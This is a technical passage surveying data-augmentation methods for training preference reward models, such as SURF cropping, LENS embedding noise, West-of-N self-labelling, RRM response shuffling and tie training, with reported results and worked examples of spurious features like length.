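Suppose two clips are nearly identical, except that in one the robot opens the window at the last step. The teacher prefers that clip. With SURF's settings, a random crop includes the last step only about 10% of the time. In the other 90% of crops, neither clip shows the robot opening the window, but one is still labelled as preferred.

The risk depends on when the decisive event happens. Every crop includes the middle 30 steps, so an event there is never cut, but an event at a random moment is cut from one crop in six.

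Such labels don't necessarily harm the policy. To fit them, the reward model has to credit whatever the successful robot was doing just before it opened the window. That can make the task easier to learn, much as Christiano and colleagues suggested for learned rewards that credit behaviour leading up to a reward. But the model could also reward a robot for moving its hand to the window and leaving it there. And if the important event is a mistake, such as dropping a cup, a crop that ends before the mistake trains the reward model to penalise a good approach.

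The walking and running tasks are a mild test of this problem. Their true rewards depend on things like speed and posture at every step, so removing a few steps rarely changes which clip is better. A task decided by one brief event would be a harder test. Park and colleagues also varied how much the crop length could differ from its average. Every setting improved on PEBBLE, but allowing a difference of up to 20 steps either way did slightly worse than allowing up to 10.

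### More crops from each label

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023), each labelled pair produces 20 cropped pairs at once, each keeping 35 to 45 of the original 50 steps. SURF makes one crop at a time but draws a new one at each training step, so it also uses many crops of the same pair over a training run.

Hu and colleagues compared 0, 10, 20 and 100 crops per pair. Twenty usually worked well, but more crops didn't reliably lead to better policies. One would expect this if crops mainly teach the reward model to ignore small changes in timing, since after enough examples it would have little left to learn from them.

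Crops also contain only states that were already in the labelled clips, so the choice of clips matters more than the number of copies. In PEBBLE and SURF, the teacher labels pairs on which the predictions of several reward models differ. Hu and colleagues found that these pairs often show behaviour that the current policy is unlikely to produce. Their method instead picks pairs at random from the policy's most recent runs and trains the policy more often on those runs. When they added the parts one at a time, these changes were essential to the method's success, while cropping helped in most but not all tasks.

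They also ran SURF again, using its published code. The table shows six of their 15 settings. The first three rows give true reward and the last three give success rates, averaged over five runs:

| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking (100) | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Cheetah, running (100) | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Four-legged robot, walking (1,000) | 491 | 458 | 670 |
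| Unlocking a door (2,000) | 74% | 51% | 80% |
| Opening a drawer (3,000) | 58% | 47% | 65% |
| Opening a door (3,000) | 80% | 50% | 84% |

SURF did worse than PEBBLE in six of the 15 settings, including all three arm tasks. SURF's success rates had standard deviations of about 40 percentage points, so the results don't prove that SURF is harmful on these tasks, but they suggest its advantage is less reliable than the original experiments implied. Cropping alone is unlikely to explain the poor results, because the most successful method also used crops.

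In Hu and colleagues' one experiment with real human labels, two people compared 100 pairs of clips of the running cheetah, and the method again learned faster than PEBBLE. The simulated teacher would sometimes prefer a cheetah that was lying down but moving forward to one that was standing still, whereas people would usually choose the standing one. The "true" reward in these simulations can therefore differ from what people want, and a method that recovers it well will also reproduce its flaws.

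### Blurring part of the picture

When the reward model's input is a camera image, developers can alter the image instead of the timing. *A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023) compares each frame with the previous one to find the pixels that changed. It treats those pixels as the important part of the image, because they usually show the robot or something it moved. Blurring the rest should therefore not change the reward.

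They add the blurred clips to the training data with their original labels, and also add a second term to the loss:

loss = L(labelled pairs) + 0.6 · (average difference between the rewards of original and blurred clips)

The second term is stricter than a copied label, which only requires the better clip to have the higher total reward. This term pushes each blurred frame to have the same reward as the original. It doesn't need a label, so it could also use clips that nobody has compared.

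The tasks were driving a car up a hill, making a four-legged robot walk, and using a robot arm to sweep a puck into a goal. With 1,000 labels for each of the first two and 10,000 for the third, the policies earned more true reward than PEBBLE's, especially early in training. Verma and Kambhampati compared only the full method with PEBBLE, so it isn't clear whether the improvement came from the copied labels or the extra loss term.

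Pixels that don't change can still affect the reward. In the sweeping task, the reward depends on the position of a stationary goal, so a reward model that learned to ignore everything stationary couldn't tell whether the puck was in the right place. The paper's text also describes altering the unimportant pixels, while its formula blurs the pixels that changed, which would include the moving robot. If the experiments followed the formula, their success is little evidence about whether the background is safe to ignore.

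### Adding noise to embeddings

Cropping an answer could remove its conclusion, and rewording it usually requires another language model. LENS, the method in *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025), alters the response's embedding instead of writing new text. The embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response.

A small network called a variational autoencoder first learns to compress each embedding from 4,096 numbers to 16 and reconstruct it. It represents each response as a distribution over nearby points instead of a single one, so that points close to the original also decode to plausible embeddings. An extra term in its loss pushes preferred and rejected responses apart.

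LENS then adds random noise to the 16 numbers, keeps the most probable versions and decodes them. It pairs versions of the preferred response with versions of the rejected one. With one noisy copy of each, a single labelled pair becomes four. Another small network learns to score the embeddings from the original and new pairs.

This assumes that responses with similar embeddings are about equally good. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" might have similar embeddings, though only one is true. Nobody can check the new pairs by reading them, because the altered embeddings don't correspond to any written response. Tao and colleagues instead checked them with a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs. It ordered 93.9% of the new pairs the same way as the originals, so by this measure about 6% of the labels became wrong. The average difference in score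 fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.64.

For the main experiment, the researchers started with 1,000 labelled pairs and expanded them up to eightfold. They used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses, then scored the chosen responses with a gold reward model:

| Way of adding pairs | Helpful and harmless chat: original → 8× | Summaries: original → 8× |
|---|---|---|
| New text, whole reward model trained | 1.49 → 1.93 | 0.69 → 1.23 |
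| New text, small network on embeddings | 1.43 → 1.73 | 0.78 → 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 → 1.46 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| LENS | 1.43 → 2.20 | 0.78 → 1.48 |

The comparison is impressive because the text-based methods had their new responses labelled by a reward model trained on the full datasets, with over 100,000 examples each, while LENS used only the 1,000 original labels. LENS also generated its pairs in 0.2 hours, while the text-based methods took 3.6 hours. The researchers also fine-tuned language models on responses chosen by the two types of reward model, and GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on the LENS reward model's choices 61% of the time.

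Since LENS adds no new judgements, its benefit probably comes from making the scoring network smoother. With 4,096 inputs and 1,000 pairs, a network can easily fit accidental differences. The autoencoder discards most of those differences, so training on its output should push the network to rely on the main ways responses vary. The amount of noise also matters. With a fourfold expansion of the chat data, the gold score was 1.63 at a noise variance of 0.001, 1.96 at 0.01, and 1.51 at 1.

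The autoencoder may also make the new pairs too easy for the reward model to tell apart, because it uses the labels during training and has separate final encoding layers for preferred and rejected responses. When Tao and colleagues pushed the two groups further apart, performance fell. They suspect that the reward model could then distinguish the groups trivially.

All these results measure gold scores or GPT-4's choices, not human judgements. Best-of-16 is also mild optimisation, so the experiments don't show whether LENS prevents the failures that appear under stronger optimisation.

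### What LENS's theorems require

Tao and colleagues prove two theorems. The first gives a lower limit on the difference in score between the two items in a new pair, as judged by the best reward function that the small network can represent:

new difference ≥ original difference − 2L_r(L_g t + ε)^α

Here t is the size of the added noise and ε is the autoencoder's largest error in reconstructing an embedding. L_g limits how quickly the decoded embedding can change as the noise grows, and L_r and α limit how quickly the score can change with the embedding. The new pair is guaranteed to keep its order only if the original difference exceeds the amount subtracted, so the guarantee does not cover pairs of nearly equal quality. The theorem also depends on the largest reconstruction error, but the researchers measured the average.

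The second theorem is about when the extra pairs reduce the reward model's error. Suppose there are N original pairs, and augmentation increases the total to kN. The proof compares upper limits on the error with and without augmentation:

limit with augmentation / limit without = 1/√k + (1 − 1/k) · ρ · N^(1/2 − p)

The first term shrinks as k grows, because more pairs reduce random error. The second term is the bias from using artificial pairs. It depends on a constant ρ and on p, which sets how quickly the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls with more data, in proportion to 1/N^p. Augmentation lowers the limit only if the ratio is below 1.

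This requires fewer than about 66 original pairs. The paper gives 66 as a minimum because its proof reverses an inequality. The researchers measured p as about 0.26, and their other estimates give ρ ≈ 0.37, so the bias term is 0.37 · N^0.24, which grows with N. For a large k, the ratio is below 1 only if N is less than about 66. With 1,000 original pairs and an eightfold expansion, the ratio is about 2, so the limit on the error roughly doubles.

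Because p = 0.26 is below 0.5, the autoencoder improves more slowly than the random error shrinks, so its bias matters more in larger datasets. A minimum size would follow if p were above 0.5, because the bias would then matter less as the dataset grew.

The first term of the formula is also too optimistic, because it treats all kN pairs as independent examples, even though noisy copies of one pair share a single human judgement.

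The second theorem compares upper limits on the error, and the actual error can fall even when its limit rises, so the theorem doesn't show that LENS makes reward models worse. In the experiments, a fourfold expansion helped at every size from 100 to 50,000 original pairs. With 100 pairs, the gold score rose from 0.68 to 0.93. The evidence for LENS comes from these experiments, and the second theorem doesn't explain their results.

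### Deriving labels from a ranking

If a person prefers A to B and B to C, a developer can infer that the person prefers A to C. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses this inference to get more labels from each answer. Its method keeps a ranked list of the robot's runs, with equally good runs sharing a place. It selects the new run whose position would give the most information about the reward network's weights. A person then compares that run with runs already on the list until its place is clear, and the method uses the current reward model to choose where the comparisons start. Once the run has a place, the method adds a labelled pair for it and every other run on the list.

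An efficient sorting method needs at most 119 comparisons to rank 30 runs with no ties, and the ranking gives labels for all 435 possible pairs.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on six small grid worlds with spurious features. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and is calm when it stops. In most training runs, a successful agent walks to the goal and stops there, so calm water predicts success. If the reward model learns to reward calm water, an agent trained on it will stand still anywhere.

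With the same number of human answers, the ranking method earned more true reward than ordinary training in all six tasks. In a task where the agent must avoid lava, the average rose from 8.7 to 17.7. The improvement was slight in two tasks. With only five runs per task, just one of the six differences was significant at the 5% level.

To see which part of the method helped, the researchers did 25 runs of each version and counted those in which the final policy earned little true reward:

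| Version | Failed runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 2 |
| Without derived labels | 3 |
| Without choosing informative runs | 4 |
| Without ranking or derived labels | 6 |
| Ordinary training | 6 |

Removing the derived labels caused only one more failure, which could easily be chance. A small effect is to be expected because a reward model gives each run a single score. If it scores A above B and B above C, it already scores A above C, so the derived label adds little.

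Derived labels can also be too certain. If a person prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, but the derived label sets this probability to 100%.

A mistake in the ranking can mislabel many pairs. If a person compares the best of 30 runs with one in the middle and picks the wrong one, the sorting method places the best run in the lower half. That run then loses to about 15 runs it should beat. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in their simulated answers low and acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to noise.

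Combining answers from several people can fail even if nobody makes a mistake. If three equally large groups rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, two thirds of people prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C. But two thirds also prefer C to A, which is the opposite of the label A > C derived from the first two preferences.

### Labelling imagined behaviour

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers robots that have to learn from recorded data because trial and error would be dangerous. SURF can label new behaviour as the robot produces it, but a robot limited to recordings produces none. LEASE therefore uses the recordings to train a model of the environment that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The policy acts inside this model to generate pairs of simulated runs, and a reward model trained on human-labelled pairs then labels them.

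LEASE trains several reward models and keeps a model-labelled pair only if the predicted preference has high confidence and the models largely agree. It then retrains the reward models on the human labels and the selected pairs. On D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data, LEASE used fewer human labels than the baseline, and its policies performed about as well.

Requiring the reward models to agree can remove pairs whose labels are guesses, but not pairs that they all mislabel. The environment model may also introduce error by generating behaviour that could never happen. A confident preference between two impossible runs might not help at all in predicting preferences between real ones.

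### Pairing the best and worst responses

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) applies self-labelling to language models. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N", and the algorithm is simple:

1. Train a base preference model on the labelled pairs.
2. For each new prompt, sample N responses from the policy.
3. Use the base model to find the best and worst of them, and add these as a pair with the best one labelled as preferred.
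4. If desired, remove pairs when the base model isn't confident enough or when either response is too improbable under the policy.
5. Train a new reward model on the original and added pairs.

Choosing the extremes should make the labels more reliable, because a large difference in quality is easier to judge than a small one. In support, Pace and colleagues prove that if the base model's predicted probability is never wrong by more than ε, then as N grows without limit, the label on the new pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, that would be at least 90%.

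They tested the method on summaries, helpful and harmless dialogue, and general conversation. They trained the base model on half of the existing labels. The policy then generated 64 responses to each prompt from the other half, and they trained the new reward model on equal numbers of original and added pairs. Its accuracy on held-out human labels rose by up to about 2.3 percentage points, roughly twice what Stiennon and colleagues gained by doubling their human data.

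Best-of-64 sampling and reinforcement learning also produced better responses with the new reward models, and the gains were similar to or larger than those from adding the same amount of human data. One likely reason is that the added pairs come from the policy, so the reward model is trained on the kinds of responses it will later score. The gains were larger when the base model was better.

These are the only experiments in this section that report both accuracy and policy quality, but both measures could miss a bias that the labellers share. Accuracy was measured on held-out labels from the same datasets as the training labels. GPT-4 and a preference model trained on the held-out labels judged the policies.

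### When the reward model is confident and wrong

Self-labelling can strengthen a bias without adding any evidence for it. The earlier reward model, whose only input was which answer was longer, learned a bonus of 1.39 from 100 comparisons, 80 of which the longer answer won. If that model now labels 900 new pairs and always picks the longer answer, longer answers will have won 980 of 1,000 comparisons, and retraining will raise the bonus to ln(980/20) = 3.89. The model's predicted probability that the longer answer wins will rise from 80% to 98%.

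Keeping the predicted probabilities as labels would avoid this. If each new pair counted as 80% of a win for the longer answer and 20% for the shorter one, the bonus would stay at 1.39. SURF's 99% threshold would also avoid it, by excluding all 900 pairs.

Thresholds don't help when the reward model is confident about its mistakes. In the earlier example with types A, B and C, the reward model gave the highest score to C, which was the worst type and made up 1% of responses. If the reward model labels random pairs, it gets only about 2% of them wrong, because few of them contain a C. With West-of-64, 47% of prompts have at least one C among their 64 responses. For each of these prompts, C becomes the preferred response in the new pair, so 47% of the added labels are wrong.

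Filtering by confidence makes this worse. The reward model gives C a 95% chance of beating B, but A only a 73% chance. Keeping the most confident half of the pairs would therefore raise the share of wrong labels to about 95%. Removing improbable responses might help if individual type C responses are unusual enough.

The West-of-N theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the base model is never far wrong about any pair. Here the true chance that C beats B is below 1%, so ε is about 0.95 and the guaranteed accuracy, 1 − 2ε, is negative.

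The example is extreme, and the gains in Pace and colleagues' experiments suggest that their base models weren't making such errors often. But the results of self-labelling vary with how the model chooses the labels. Tao and colleagues tried three versions as comparisons for LENS, again expanding 1,000 pairs eightfold. The gold score on the chat data started at 1.49. It rose to 1.77 when the language model judged its own answers and to 1.63 when it used its own reward scores, but fell to 1.32 when it labelled the answer it assigned the higher probability as the better one.

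Developers can check for this problem by asking people to label a small random sample of the added pairs. In the example with C, about nine of every 20 labels would be wrong, so developers would almost certainly find the error with only 20 human judgements.

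## Re-pairing prompts and responses, and training on ties

Cropping clips and copying labels do not stop length from predicting the label when the better answers in the data are usually longer, because altered copies of those answers are usually longer too. Developers can weaken the link between length and label by pairing responses with prompts they weren't written for, or by adding ties between equally good responses.

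### How RRM shuffles responses

RRM (short for "robust reward model") is the method of Liu and colleagues. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second. In this graph, arrows run from the prompt and responses to quality, from the responses alone to artefacts, and from quality to the label. Ordinary preference pairs may not show whether another arrow runs from artefacts to the label, so RRM adds pairs designed to rule it out:

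1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each example gets two random partners.
2. Take the example's own prompt and all six responses from the three examples, which can form 15 pairs.
3. If both responses in a pair were written for the prompt, keep the human label. If only one was, label it as preferred. If neither was, label the pair as a tie.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three questions, which ask what RAM, CPU and GPU stand for in computing. The preferred answers are correct and in bold. The rejected ones are wrong and in plain type, such as "Royal Air Maroc" for RAM. Under the RAM question, the pairs are:

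| Responses compared | Pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The two RAM answers | 1 | "Random Access Memory" is better |
| A RAM answer and a CPU or GPU answer | 8 | the RAM answer is better |
| Two CPU or GPU answers | 6 | tie |

"Royal Air Maroc" is therefore preferred to "Central Processing Unit", although the second is in bold and correctly answers the question it was written for. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still acceptable for its prompt, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

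In nine of the 15 pairs, exactly one response is in bold. The bold response wins the original pair, wins two and loses two of the off-topic pairs, and ties the other four. Counting a tie as half a win, the bold response has five wins out of nine. A reward model whose only input was bold type would learn a bonus of ln(5/4) = 0.22 from these pairs. If it were trained on the original pair alone, the bonus would grow without limit.

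### What RRM changed in practice

The reward model is Gemma-2-9b-it, a language model with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. It takes both responses as input and predicts which is better, instead of scoring each one separately.

Shuffling creates 14 new pairs for every original, and most of them are too easy to teach the reward model much. The researchers therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept a pair only if the predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, with a tie labelled 0.5. In the pairs they kept, the ordinary model either gave the on-topic response at most an 80% chance of winning or clearly favoured one of two off-topic responses. Roughly a third of the pairs they checked passed, which left 2.4 million pairs including the originals.

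Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%, but not in every section:

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% |
| RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% |

The large gain on Chat Hard makes sense, since that section includes polished responses to a slightly different prompt, and RRM trains the reward model to reject responses to other prompts. Reasoning also fell with a smaller model of 2 billion parameters, by 2.2 points, and the average rose by only 1.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that part of what makes reasoning good doesn't depend on the prompt. RRM would teach a reward model to ignore that part, because it labels a sound proof and a flawed one as a tie whenever neither answers the question.

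To test policies, the researchers had Gemma-2-9b-it write five responses to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. They also tried best-of-64. AlpacaEval 2 automatically compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's, and its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the advantage of longer answers.

| Reward model | Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length (characters) |
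|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| Ordinary | best-of-64 | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| RRM | best-of-64 | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |

The 19-point gain with DPO mostly reflects answers that became much shorter without losing more often, since the plain win rate rose by only 2.2 points. ODIN, a reward model that separates length from quality but doesn't address other artefacts, achieved 15 of the 19 points. Its plain win rate was lower, though, so RRM's answers seem to have been better as well as short. The best-of-64 results are stronger evidence, because the plain win rate rose by 5.4 points while the answers shrank by 40%.

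The ties contributed little. Leaving them out lowered the length-controlled win rate by 0.8 points but raised the result on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, from 8.31 to 8.44. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model scored 7.27. So almost all of the benefit came from pairs in which an on-topic response beats an off-topic one. Crome, a later method that mainly rewrites responses, still includes off-topic ties.

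### Whether the artefact still counts when both responses are on topic

Liu and colleagues present a proof that training on the original and added pairs leaves no causal arrow from artefacts to the label, but the proof supports only the narrower claim that the rules for labelling the added pairs ignore artefacts. The original pairs are still in the training data, and in those pairs quality and artefacts are still correlated. A reward model could learn to ignore bold type in off-topic responses but still reward it in on-topic ones.

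Suppose a reward model gives every off-topic response a score of 0, a plain on-topic response 5 and a bold on-topic response 10. In the RAM example, these scores give each preferred response at least a 99% chance of winning and each tie exactly 50%, so the model fits all 15 pairs almost perfectly. Now suppose a user asks what TPU stands for in computing, and the candidates are "Tensor Processing Unit" in plain type and "Thermoplastic polyurethane" in bold. Both are attempts to answer the question, so both count as on-topic, and the wrong answer scores 10 while the correct one scores 5. Comparisons between on-topic responses matter most because a policy under optimisation writes almost nothing else.

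Experiments suggest that training doesn't usually produce such an extreme reward model. Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred responses in the training data and none of the rejected ones. They then sampled 8 or 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them, and used each reward model to choose the best. RRM chose responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. The result was similar when they used an emoji instead of the phrase.

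All the candidates in these tests were answers to the prompt, so what RRM learned from off-topic pairs must have carried over to on-topic ones, at least partly. The shorter best-of-64 answers are further evidence of this. But being more robust than an ordinary reward model is a weaker result than ignoring the phrase completely. A reward model that ignored it would choose answers containing the phrase exactly as often as they appeared among the candidates.

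RRM can also teach a reward model to ignore qualities that should matter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that safety should matter whatever the prompt, but RRM labels a safe and an unsafe response as a tie when both are off-topic. It can also mislabel refusals. "I can't help with that" might be paired with a request for bomb-making instructions, where it would be the right answer. RRM would treat it as off-topic and prefer the rejected response to that request, even if that response gave the instructions. Accuracy on the Safety section didn't fall in either experiment, so such cases may be too rare to do much harm. Liu and colleagues propose removing pairs whose preferred response gets a low score from a separate safety model.

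### Swapping in answers to similar questions

A response to a random prompt is usually easy to recognise as off-topic. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier used swaps that are harder to detect in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, pairs prompts that have similar wording but different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for, and tests whether a reward model can match each answer to its prompt. They built it from datasets for question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing.

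Reward models based on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, chose the right response for a prompt only 53.6% of the time, compared with 75.6% on ordinary test pairs from the same datasets. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, got 82.8%. When the reward models instead had to choose which of two prompts a response belonged to, they scored 49.4%. This result is less worrying because best-of-N never compares scores for different prompts.

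Shen and colleagues first tried to improve the reward models by replacing words in the responses with synonyms. They made five altered versions of each pair and trained on one of the most unusual in place of the original, so the dataset didn't grow. Combined with a step that averages each score with the scores of similar training examples, this raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.3%. Removing the synonyms lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The small effect is unsurprising, because learning that two wordings mean the same thing doesn't help a reward model distinguish RAM from ROM.

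They then trained a reward model directly on swapped pairs from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and used it to train a policy. On 500 test questions, human raters preferred this policy's answers 42.2% of the time and those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model 31.1% of the time. Ratings of usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, but ratings of factual accuracy rose only from 49.1% to 50.0%. The wrong answer in a swapped pair responds to a similar but different question, so these pairs may do little to teach a reward model to spot a false answer to the right question.

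### Ties between answers to the same prompt

Ties between equally good responses that both answer the prompt can directly affect the comparisons that RRM's ties miss. Moya and colleagues call this method tie training. The developer collects pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, picks a winner for each pair at random, and mixes the pairs into the ordinary training data. The loss function stays the same.

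Let m be the difference between the two scores. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss and its gradient are

loss = −½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

gradient = σ(m) − ½ = ½ tanh(m/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from −1 to 1. The gradient is zero when the scores are equal and never exceeds ½. Random labels work because a label that contradicts the reward model has a larger effect than one that agrees with it. With a bonus of 1.39 for the longer response, a label saying that it won pushes the bonus up with a strength of 0.2, and a label saying that it lost pushes the bonus down with a strength of 0.8. On average, the bonus falls.

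In the earlier example, the longer response won 80 of 100 comparisons and length was the reward model's only input. If a developer adds T ties in which one response is longer, each counts as half a win for it, so the best-fitting bonus becomes

w = ln[(80 + T/2) / (20 + T/2)]

| Ties added | Share of wins for the longer response | Bonus for being longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 100 | 65% | 0.62 |
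| 300 | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 900 | 53% | 0.12 |

The bonus never quite reaches zero, so it still determines which of two otherwise equal responses scores higher, but a modest difference in quality can now outweigh it.

Ties have a different effect when the reward model can also use a causal feature. The earlier formula for the weight on a spurious feature, with one causal and one spurious feature and small score differences, becomes

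w_s = 2(v_c m_s − k m_c) / (v_c(v_s + t) − k²)

where t is the number of ties per ordinary pair multiplied by the average squared spurious difference in the ties. The ties change only the bottom of the fraction. They therefore shrink the weight towards zero and can't reverse its sign. Moya and colleagues' general theorem needs an extra stability assumption, but this simple case doesn't. If the spurious weight was already zero, as in the 800 hypothetical pairs with correctness as an input, ties leave it at zero.

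The formula also shows why ties with large spurious differences are worth more. When spurious features are equally variable in every direction and uncorrelated, Moya and colleagues show that tie training multiplies the spurious weight by at most

α / (α + (1 − α)s)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, and s is the average squared spurious difference in the ties divided by the same average in the ordinary pairs. If s is 1, making half the dataset ties at least halves the weight. If s is 5, making just 10% of the dataset ties cuts the weight by about 36%.

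Their hotel experiment supports this. With the correlation reversed, accuracy rose from 64% without ties to 77% with ties that differed little in the irrelevant details, and to 87% with ties that differed a lot. Accuracy on pairs like those in training barely changed. The small neural network, whose accuracy had stayed near 25% however much data it received, reached about 70% when a quarter of its training pairs were ties. This improvement took around 32,000 training pairs, and ties made little visible difference with much smaller datasets.

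### Where the ties come from

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* suggests letting annotators mark two responses as about equally good and keeping those pairs, which some companies appear to collect and then discard. Developers can also ask a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, and have people or another model check the result. Developers don't have to name the spurious features, but the tied responses have to differ in them. For example, ties between responses of equal length can't reduce a bonus for length.

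Annotators could instead examine each near-tie more closely and pick the slightly better response. According to the post, spurious features are especially likely to sway such close judgments. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. With 300 such labels, the bonus in the length example would fall to 0.62 instead of 0.30, and with unlimited labels it would settle at 0.41 instead of 0.

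A developer could also look for pairs in which the better response is shorter. These reduce the bonus faster than ties do, because every label contradicts the reward model. In the length example, 60 of them bring the bonus to exactly zero. But 100 would bring it to −0.41, and the reward model would then penalise length, which can't happen from adding too many ties.

All of this depends on someone being able to recognise when two answers are equally good. A commenter on the post describes a case where labellers reward answers that look good at a glance, and the best available check is a more careful look, which is also fallible. The author agrees that ties chosen by careful inspection can reduce the weight the reward model gives to looking good at a glance, but can't correct for what careful inspection misses.

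### Choosing which ties to use

Training on many ties takes a lot of computation, and ties whose responses the reward model already scores alike do not improve it. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues work out which ties help most.

They measure spurious reliance as the average squared contribution of spurious features to the difference in score. The influence of a tie is how fast this quantity falls when training gives the tie a small weight. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features,

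influence = (β / 2N) · tanh(m/2) · a

where N is the number of ordinary pairs and m is the score difference that a model trained without ties gives the pair. The factor a measures how well the tie pushes against the model's current reliance, after the other weights have adjusted. It can have the opposite sign to m, in which case the tie makes things worse. To a first approximation influences add up, so the best set of k ties is the k with the largest influence.

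Calculating a requires the spurious features and the curvature of the loss, and developers usually know neither. The researchers therefore propose ranking ties by the absolute value of m, which only requires scoring the responses. They prove that no other ranking based on m alone is better on average if the spurious differences in the ties are normally distributed with the same pattern of variation as in the training data. The expected influence is then proportional to m · tanh(m/2), so a tie with a score difference of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a difference of 0.5.

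RRM's filter happens to apply a similar rule. It keeps a tie only if the ordinary reward model's prediction is at least 20 percentage points away from 50%, which corresponds to a score difference of at least 0.85. But the theory doesn't cover RRM, because two responses written for different prompts generally differ in causal features too.

In each experiment, the researchers trained a model without ties, used it to rank a pool of ties, and then trained a new model on the ordinary pairs plus the chosen ties. They made each tie by taking a preferred response and changing only its spurious features. The language-model tasks used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One was a new version of the hotel task. In the other, a safe response always beat an unsafe one, and the safe response usually contained more of a blue diamond emoji. The table shows accuracy on test pairs where the spurious features carry no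 information:

| Task | Ties used | No ties | Random ties | Largest score differences | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 of 500 | 71.0% | 77.1% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Hotels | 500 of 2,000 | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis | 500 of 2,000 | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

This test is more informative than one with the correlation reversed, where a model that had learned to penalize the emoji would also do well. With the hotel correlations reversed, accuracy was 30.5% without ties, 74.6% with 500 random ties and 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by score difference. In a small neural network, selecting the ties raised the corresponding accuracy by about 7.5 points. Ranking ties by estimated influence did about as well as ranking them by score difference in most settings and worse on emojis, so the extra calculation seems to have little benefit.

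Qwen3-4B, a larger language model, relied even more on the irrelevant hotel details, and its accuracy was 12.7% when the correlations were reversed. Training on 500 ties raised this to 27.2% when the ties were chosen at random and to 62.6% when they were the ones with the largest score differences, though the researchers ran this test only once.

They also compared training a new model with continuing to train the old one. With the full pool of hotel ties, the new model reached 95.3% on the reversed test and the old one only 80.2%. The old model's accuracy improved with the extra training, but it also became more sensitive to the irrelevant details. With only 100 ties, continued training gave higher accuracy, 67.3% against 55.9% for the new model.

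Every pool in these experiments consisted of ties known to be equal or very nearly so. Selecting ties by score difference could backfire when the ties are less reliable, because a large difference may mean that one response is better. Suppose a pool has 900 real ties, whose score differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 100 false ties, whose differences have a standard deviation of 2. The 100 pairs with the largest differences would include about 61 false ties, compared with about 10 in a random sample of 100. Developers who select ties this way should have people check the selected pairs, not just a sample of the pool.

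### When the "spurious" feature is useful

In the emoji task, adding all the ties lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on test pairs with the same correlation as in training. The linear model's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.2%, but accuracy on hotels didn't fall. A spurious feature can be a useful clue to quality when the reward model can't judge quality well, and training on ties removes that clue.

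The 800 hypothetical pairs show how large this cost can be. Take the reward model that misjudges which response is correct in 20% of pairs, and add 800 ties that it rightly sees as equally correct but that differ in length:

| | Bonus for being correct | Bonus for being longer | Picks the correct response, same kind of data | Picks the correct response, correlation with length reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
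| No ties | 0.74 | 1.18 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 800 ties | 0.87 | 0.47 | 80% | 80% |

When trained without ties, the reward model always picks the longer response, which is correct in 700 of the 800 pairs. When trained with ties, it uses an imperfect estimate of correctness instead. Its accuracy falls by 7.5 percentage points on data similar to its training data but no longer depends on length. This change is probably worthwhile if a policy will be optimised against the reward model, because the policy can easily make wrong answers longer, but it makes the model worse at ranking responses similar to those in the training data.

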